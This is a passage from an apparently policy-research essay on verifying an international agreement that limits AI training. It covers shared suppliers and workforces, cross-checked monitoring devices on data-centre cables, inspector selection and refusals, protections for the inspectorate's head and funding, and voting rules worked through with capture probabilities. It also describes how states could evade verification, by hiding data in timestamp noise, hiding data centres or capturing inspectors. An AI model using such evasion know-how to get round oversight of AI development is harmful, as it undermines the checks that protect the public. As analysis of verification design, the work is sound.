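Network taps and analog sensors measure different things, but both may need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides physically secure. If one state compromises that cluster, it can distort the results of both layers. The cluster also needs chips, which may come from the company that makes the chips in the first layer.

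Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same workforce, and intelligence agencies may recruit human sources from it too. Harack and colleagues do not rely on whistleblowers for military or secret government projects. They point out that a state can keep secret work away from anyone who might report it, choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

A calculation shows how much a shared weakness matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be a violator's chances of evading two separate checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is p₁p₂. Harack and colleagues give an example with chances of 20 and 5 per cent, which makes the combined chance 1 per cent. Now let c be the chance that the violator has captured a supplier on which both checks depend, so that both fail together. The chance of evading both becomes

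c + (1 − c)p₁p₂

If c is 10 per cent, the result is 10.9 per cent, almost eleven times as high. Adding more checks that depend on the same supplier cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent. Adding a check from a separate source would cut it to about 5.5 per cent, even if that check caught only half of all violations. States should therefore prefer a mediocre check with different suppliers and staff to an excellent one that shares them with the existing checks.

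Baker and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty by listing untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for chip security features. They also expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could be ready much sooner, but they share a workforce.

National intelligence comes closest to an independent layer of verification, because each state controls its own agency and needs no neutral party. But other countries find its evidence hard to check. A government can make a false accusation and say that its proof is too secret to show, and it may be unable to convince anybody even when its accusation is true.

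### A shared technical body and two national systems

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. The coalition would have a common technical body, but the agreement also provides for the United States and China to carry out their own verification.

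This arrangement protects well against false clearance. If China captured the technical body, American verifiers could still find a violation, and Chinese verifiers could do the same if the United States captured it. Neither power would have to wait for a director or a board to forward a finding.

It offers less protection against false accusation and espionage, the two dangers neutral inspectorates are meant to reduce. If the two national systems disagree, the technical body's view would influence only governments that still consider the body neutral.

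Smaller members would depend on the technical body much more than the two leaders, the United States and China, would. A country without its own satellites or chip experts would have to trust what the technical body, the United States or China told it. The two leaders would have their own information, so they would lose less if the body weakened. Members therefore need different degrees of neutrality from the same body.

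Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move between such arrangements over time. They might start with inspectors from credible third parties and gradually hand the work to each other's inspectors as confidence grows. If no international body is ready, they might instead start with each other's inspectors and create such a body later.

### Two devices on one cable

Rivals may be able to record data without trusting the same equipment. As a question for future research, Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of installing two or more devices, each designed independently by a different party. The devices would all produce the same cryptographic commitments, but only the inspected state's device would keep the underlying data.

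In one possible check of state A by state B, each state first attaches its own device to a cable that leaves a rack of AI chips in A's data centre.

1. A block of data, x, passes along the cable. A's device generates a random number, r, and shares it with B's device. The random number prevents B's government from guessing the contents of x and testing the guess against the code.
2. Both devices calculate the same code, H(x, r), using a published method. A's device stores x and r, while B's device erases them.
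3. B's device signs its code with a secret key, so that A cannot replace the code with another.
4. A compares the two codes before B's leaves the building. Only one code is correct, so B's device has no room to hide stolen data in it. The signature must also have only one valid form, or B could use the choice between forms to send a hidden message.
5. Later B picks this block for inspection. A takes x and r to a computer that both sides guard. The computer recalculates the code, checks that the data fit what A declared, and reports yes or no to both.

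If either A's or B's device records false data, their codes will differ. Each state has to make sure that its own supplier has not been captured by its rival, but neither needs to trust the other's supplier or find a Swiss company that both trust.

A mismatch between the two devices' codes is harder to handle, because A can accuse B's device of inventing data and B can accuse A's of altering them. A's stored copy cannot settle the dispute, since A might have changed it. Two honest governments could probably trace a technical fault together, but a dishonest one could create mismatches to stall the process, much as half of the Korean commission could block a finding.

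Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third device from a credible third party and alerting everyone if any code differs. Under this rule, a captured third device can cause false alarms but cannot hide a disagreement between the other two. This gives the third party much less power to abuse than a majority rule would. If two matching codes out of three counted as proof, a state that captured the third supplier could outvote its rival.

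### What guards and inspectors still have to do

The two devices provide evidence only about the cable they are attached to. Inspectors still have to establish that there is no second cable or hidden radio, and that nobody has replaced a device since the last visit. They also have to supervise repairs. A's guards will normally control the building, so B depends on A to admit its inspectors. A could refuse skilled inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment experts.

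The devices would also miss much of the communication between chips inside a rack, because the chips exchange too much data to log in full. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could hide information in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. No device in a declared data centre can reveal an undeclared one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task, for which states would need intelligence, satellites or people willing to talk.

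The jointly guarded computer in the last step is a small version of the neutral data centre. B would worry about tampering if it stood in A's territory, and A would worry about theft if it stood in B's. A neutral host may still be the easiest compromise, and the host would have less influence if it held only a few sampled records for a few hours.

| Design | Where states no longer need a neutral party | Whom they still have to trust |
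|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Nowhere, though joint control limits what the neutral party can do | The host, the assessors and the makers of the chips |
| FlexHEG | In judging a particular model or training run | The processor's makers, the keyholders for updates, and the inspectors who check for tampering |
| Six layers | In national intelligence | Suppliers, guards and staff that several layers share |
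| Scher and colleagues' draft | In the leading powers' own verification | The common technical body, mainly for smaller members |
| Cross-checked devices | In recording the data on a monitored cable | The guards and inspectors at the site, and whoever secures the computer that opens the records |

Separate national verification and cross-checked devices are therefore the only designs here that let a substantial task be done without a neutral party. Each state relies on its own people or equipment, so no common authority can settle a dispute between states. The neutral data centre and flexHEG mostly move the need for neutrality elsewhere. That can still be an improvement, because two hostile governments can jointly watch a locked door far more easily than they can agree on who should read their secret models.

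## Rules that could protect an AI verification body, and what they cost

Even cross-checked devices need guards and inspectors on site, and somebody has to hire, pay and dismiss them. Technical research on AI verification can leave this question aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, divides an AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them and technical mechanisms to check compliance, but covers only the mechanisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an institution. Its technical body answers to an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. The draft includes some of the protections that the older cases suggest, but omits or weakens others.

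### Who may inspect

Approving a pool of inspectors in advance makes it harder for an inspected state to refuse a team's best members, because states have to object before they know which site will be inspected or which specialists will go. Scher and colleagues propose such lists for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. But the inspected state and the state requesting the visit must also approve the team, so the inspected state can object again once it knows what the inspectors are looking for. It has to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call, and an argument over the team could use up that time. Dropping the second approval would prevent this, but a state might then have to admit someone it has come to distrust since approving the list.

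Iran lawfully removed the inspectors who knew most about enrichment, which is a reason to cap how many inspectors a state may refuse. If each state may refuse six inspectors from a pool of 60, and only five can interpret the traffic between AI chips, a state can still remove all five. The cap therefore has to apply within each skill, at perhaps one inspector in four. The body also needs reserve inspectors in each scarce skill, so that an equally able replacement is ready before a refusal takes effect. A state that had used up its refusals and then discovered a spy among the inspectors could ask an independent panel to remove that person, but it might have to reveal how it knew.

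Keeping experts in reserve is expensive because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

The experience with Iran and Iraq also supports a ban on refusing inspectors by nationality. The United States would have to change its law, which bars citizens of several countries from inspecting on American territory. A state that need not give reasons could easily evade the ban by rejecting the same people one by one, but the inspectorate could look for patterns in the refusals. All eight inspectors whom Iran removed in 2023 were French or German. If a quarter of a large pool were French or German, eight refusals that ignored nationality would all fall on that group only about once in 65,000 times (0.25⁸). Such a pattern would justify asking for reasons, but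 it would not prove discrimination, since the people with a particular skill may come from only a few countries.

Choosing inspectors at random, as in the Gujarat trial, makes it harder for a state to bribe a particular person in advance and stops the inspectorate's managers from picking someone lenient. A simple lottery might send a network engineer to examine training data, so each inspector has to be drawn from those with the skills for the task.

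Both governments also have to trust the draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a "coin-flip" protocol to generate random numbers for a monitoring device, and the same method could pick inspectors. Suppose there are 40 names, numbered from 0 to 39. Each government secretly picks a number from 0 to 999 and sends the other a cryptographic commitment to it, computed with a long random string. Both then reveal their numbers, add them and divide by 40, and the remainder picks the inspector. If the numbers are 731 and 258, the sum is 989 and the remainder is 29. Neither government can steer the result as long as the other chose at random. The government that reveals second could still back out if it disliked the name, so the rules would have to count that as a refusal.

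### Employers and later jobs

An AI verification body could employ its inspectors directly, on the model of UNMOVIC's reforms, so that a government couldn't recall inspectors it had lent. This would be harder for AI, because most of the experts work for companies or governments, and many own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but they concede that excluding every shareholder could leave too few qualified people.

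Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. These make it harder for a company to reward a lenient report with a good job later. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks, but not lead an audit.

An international inspectorate would probably have to pay people for the time they could not work elsewhere. An inspector who serves four years and then receives two years' full pay costs six years' salary for four years' work. If a quarter of its specialists are also waiting in reserve, the inspectorate pays two years' salary for each year of inspection.

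Limits on later government jobs would be much harder to enforce, because the inspector's own government would have to respect them. The Chinese or US government could promise a returning inspector a promotion, and the inspectorate could do little except withhold the inspector's pension.

### The head and the money

Scher and colleagues would give the head of their technical body a four-year term, which the council could renew once or cut short by recalling the head. Because the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could remove the head alone, but either could block a second term. The head would therefore have reason to please both countries during the first term.

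Limiting the head to one term of six or seven years would remove that dependence. This rule is an inference from the IAEA, which does not limit how many terms its head can serve. Governments could not reward good work with another term, and they would have to put up with a poor choice for longer. The head might still want a job elsewhere, as Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General shows, so the rules should bar campaigning for another post while in office. If the two powers could not agree on a successor, a deputy would have to take over automatically. Otherwise, either power could keep the office empty by refusing to agree.

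The draft lets the council recall the head without giving a reason. Judgment 2232 supports a stricter rule, under which the council could dismiss the head only for serious misconduct, after a hearing before an independent tribunal. The tribunal should rule before a dismissal takes effect, because Bustani won his case only after a successor was in office. Governments might then have to work for months with a head they no longer trusted, or for the rest of the term if the tribunal rejected their charges. They would also have a new reason to influence the choice of judges.

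Under the draft, Executive Council members pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget set on an agreed scale. This makes the technical body less dependent on donations. But if the United States and China each paid half, either could halve the budget by not paying. The United States paid only 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget when it sought to remove Bustani.

A prepaid fund would keep the technical body running for a time if a government stopped paying. A fund holding two years' spending could cover the missing half of the budget for four years if one of the two powers stopped paying. UNMOVIC had similar protection from its share of Iraq's oil revenue. A prepaid fund ties up money, and it would need outside auditors because governments would lose a legitimate way to punish waste, which is to withhold payment. The money should also be spread over banks in several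 countries, since a court or a sanctions order could freeze an account in any one of them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company should pay for audits at higher levels of assurance. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit could cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, 20 audits would cost $100 million a year, less than the price of one of ASML's EUV machines.

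### Who sees the findings

Scher and colleagues require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to keep the body's head from softening or delaying findings. That duty does not extend to other members. UNSCOM's dependence on what the NSA chose to pass on suggests a stricter rule, under which each instrument would sign its readings and send them to all parties at once.

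For AI, the raw data could include secret models and customer data, which an inspected state would not send to its rivals. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifying state receives only codes computed from the data centre's traffic. A passive optical splitter gives the inspected state a copy of everything sent on that line, so it can confirm that only the codes are leaving. Every member could hold the codes without learning what the traffic contains, and could later detect whether anyone had changed a record of it. But the inspected state has to store every record it may need to produce. Any record the inspectors select must still go to a secure facility for analysis, and most members would have to accept that facility's verdict.

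Recording dissents would stop a majority or a team leader from concealing disagreement. The idea is inferred from Korea, where the armistice treated one member's report as mere information, and from the World Bank, where staff were afraid to object. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for AI audits, an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. However, a partisan inspector could object to every report, and a named dissenter might face retaliation at home. The inspectorate could require evidence with each dissent and withhold the dissenter's name, but in a team of three a government could often guess who it was.

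If every refusal of access triggered an automatic notice, the director could not stay silent about it. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could also define non-cooperation as a violation in itself.

A notice that presumed guilt could become a pretext for an attack, because Scher and colleagues' draft allows force as a last resort when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Giving only the place, the time and the host's reason would be safer between states, although it would still expose an honest state that was protecting an unrelated secret. Notices should also cover inspections that the council blocks. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China,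 so either can stop one on its own territory before inspectors arrive.

### Equipment and hosts

Researchers have proposed using several makers for AI verification devices. Like cross-checking devices, this protects against a captured supplier, and it also protects against an export ban that stops one firm's deliveries. The inspectorate must then pay for more than one design and keep spare parts for each. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so a second design might be affordable, though making and maintaining thousands of devices would cost far more. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

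Taking finished devices apart can reveal changes made in the factory, and choosing them at random prevents the maker from preparing clean samples. If a share p of a large batch has been altered and the test always recognises an altered device, testing n devices finds at least one with a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for sampling records. If inspectors applied it to devices, they would have to destroy 299 for a 95 per cent chance of finding an alteration that affects one in a hundred, or 2,995 if it affected one in a thousand. If every device had a flaw, the first one they opened would contain it, but they might not recognise it, as happened to customers of Crypto AG.

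*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that destructive testing belongs to the highest level of Brundage and colleagues' audit scheme, a level they call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Proposals closer to use check where chips are, rather than whether someone has altered them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking users, at random and on short notice, to return exported chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could take apart some of the chips they recovered this way.

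Building sites in several countries would make it harder for one host to block a neutral data centre of the kind Harack and colleagues describe. The parties would have to pay for spare capacity and arrange guards, visas and legal immunity in each country.

### Three inspectors and one shared pressure

The number of inspectors who must agree before a team reports a violation affects how easily a government can suppress a true finding or produce a false one. Suppose a team has three inspectors, and a government has a 0.1 chance of capturing each one independently. The government is the inspected state if it wants to suppress a true finding, and a rival if it wants to produce a false one. Assume also that inspectors who aren't captured always report correctly.

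Suppose any one of three inspectors can report a violation, and a state that tries to capture them has an independent 10% chance of succeeding with each. The inspected state must capture all three to suppress a report, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1³). A rival state needs to capture only one to make a false accusation, which has a 27.1% chance (1 − 0.9³).

Under majority rule, blocking a true finding or inventing a false one requires at least two captured inspectors. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. Under unanimity, one captured inspector can block a true finding, but a rival must capture all three to invent a false one. The two earlier probabilities therefore swap, to 0.271 for blocking and 0.001 for inventing.

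If there is also a 0.05 chance that a single pressure captures all three, such as a threat from the government that pays them, the earlier figures apply only in the remaining 95 per cent of cases. Under the first rule, the chance of suppression becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051.

| Inspectors needed for a finding | Suppression | False accusation | Suppression with shared pressure | False accusation with shared pressure |
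|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.051 | 0.307 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.001 | 0.307 | 0.051 |

The shared pressure raises the chance of losing any particular inspector only from 0.1 to 0.145, but it makes suppression under the first rule about 50 times as likely. Hiring more inspectors hardly helps, because even with ten the chance of suppression is still about 0.05. Halving the shared risk with three inspectors would reduce the chance of suppression to about 0.026. An inspectorate with staff from 40 countries is still exposed if one government can stop all their salaries, cancel all their visas or close the building where they work. Such an inspectorate therefore gains more from a second funder or host than from a larger team.

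The inspectorate could also let any one inspector trigger a second visit by three new inspectors, two of whom would have to confirm the violation. If each inspector is captured independently, the chance of a false accusation falls to 0.271 × 0.028, or about 0.008. The chance of suppression is about 0.029, hardly more than with a single majority vote. But the second visit intrudes on an innocent state again and gives a guilty state time to clear the site. Repeated false alarms could also use up the 20 challenge inspections a year that Scher and colleagues allow in each country.

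### Neutral staff or declared partisans

Governments may not believe an inspector's report even if the inspector is neutral. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) examines mediators who tell one side in a dispute how willing the other is to fight. A mediator who only wants to avoid war gains by saying that the opponent will fight, because the listener may then make concessions. The listener knows this and discounts the warning. It would believe a mediator who shares its aims, since that mediator would have told it to stand firm if the opponent were weak. Kydd's example is from 1999, when Serbia's leader believed the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin about the danger of a NATO invasion because Russia was known to favour Serbia.

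A working paper by Kydd (2002), also called *Which Side Are You On?*, puts the mediator's interests into a formula. If the two sides agree on a deal that gives the listener a share x, the mediator's payoff is mx. If they fight, it is

mp − c

Here m is the mediator's bias towards the listener, p is the listener's chance of winning and c is the mediator's loss from war. When m is zero, every deal is worth the same to the mediator and war is worse, so the mediator gives whatever advice makes war least likely. The mediator is honest only when its bias towards the listener is moderate, because an extremely biased mediator would urge the listener to stand firm even against a determined opponent.

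An inspectorate may have a similar motive. If it cares most about preserving an agreement, it has a reason to report compliance, since an accusation could end both the agreement and its own work. A suspicious government would then discount its clearances but take its accusations seriously. A rival's inspectors, by contrast, would be more believable when they cleared a site than when they accused its owner. Baker and colleagues use related reasoning when they suggest that a third country might trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States, because each has an interest in checking the other.

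The comparison is limited because Kydd's mediators offer opinions that the listener cannot check, whereas inspectors can produce signed readings and samples. An inspector's motives matter less when others can test the evidence. Kydd (2006) later found that mediators trying to build trust between two parties are ineffective if they are biased towards one side or want only cooperation, though a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that mediators from democracies have more to lose by lying, because the media there are more likely to expose them. These arguments favour permanent inspectors, whose records others can check, rather than people whom governments appoint for a single visit.

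Giving declared partisans a vote makes a team easier to corrupt. Suppose one American, one Chinese and one neutral inspector decide by majority. Whenever the two partisans disagree, the neutral inspector decides, so a government needs to capture only that person. If each neutral inspector has a 0.1 chance of being captured, this team's risk of either abuse is also 0.1, compared with 0.028 for a team of three neutral inspectors who face no shared pressure. Without a neutral inspector, the partisans deadlock, as they did in Korea.

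The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens under the rules when inspectors disagree. In Korea, there was no finding. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve medium-sized AI training runs in writing before they start, so a disagreement would keep the run from starting. This guards against a dangerous model, but it also lets either country delay its rival's legitimate work.

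Partisans would be more useful as witnesses. Neutral staff could handle secret records and make the finding. An observer from each side would watch them and receive the same signed codes, and could publish a dissent but not block the report. One government would find it hard to silence both observers, since they would work for rivals. Each side would still have to admit an observer from its rival, which would bring back some of the risk of espionage.

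### A great power that is willing to leave

The most serious objection to all these protections is that no rule binds a great power that is willing to leave the agreement. The United Nations Command ended inspections in South Korea with a letter. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips under supervision, but a state that had decided to race ahead would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

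They also mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. The switches might restrain a country that left the agreement, but each side would have to give its rival a weapon that could also be used while the agreement was still in force.

Rules can still make interference visible and risky. Signed data, fixed lists of inspectors and automatic notices would leave governments fewer ways to interfere unnoticed. A great power could break the rules anyway, but its rival would be more likely to find out in time to respond.

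The rules can also make a refusal more informative. Kydd found in the working paper that even a weak party will accept a mediator biased against it if others would conclude from a refusal that it had something to hide. Suppose that 5 per cent of states are cheating, and that cheating states refuse an inspector 60 per cent of the time and honest states 10 per cent. A refusal then raises the chance that a state is cheating from 5 to 24 per cent. If an agreed pool and a cap reduced honest refusals to 1 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to 76 per cent. But if a great power refused inspectors routinely, whether or not it was cheating, its refusals would be very weak evidence of cheating.

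Other governments also have to be willing to impose the penalty. Small states may be afraid to punish the United States or China, but each of those two can punish the other by resuming the work it had agreed to stop. This threat deters cheating only if the country that kept the agreement could still catch up. If the cheating country could gain a decisive lead first, even an honest and well-protected inspectorate might warn the others too late.
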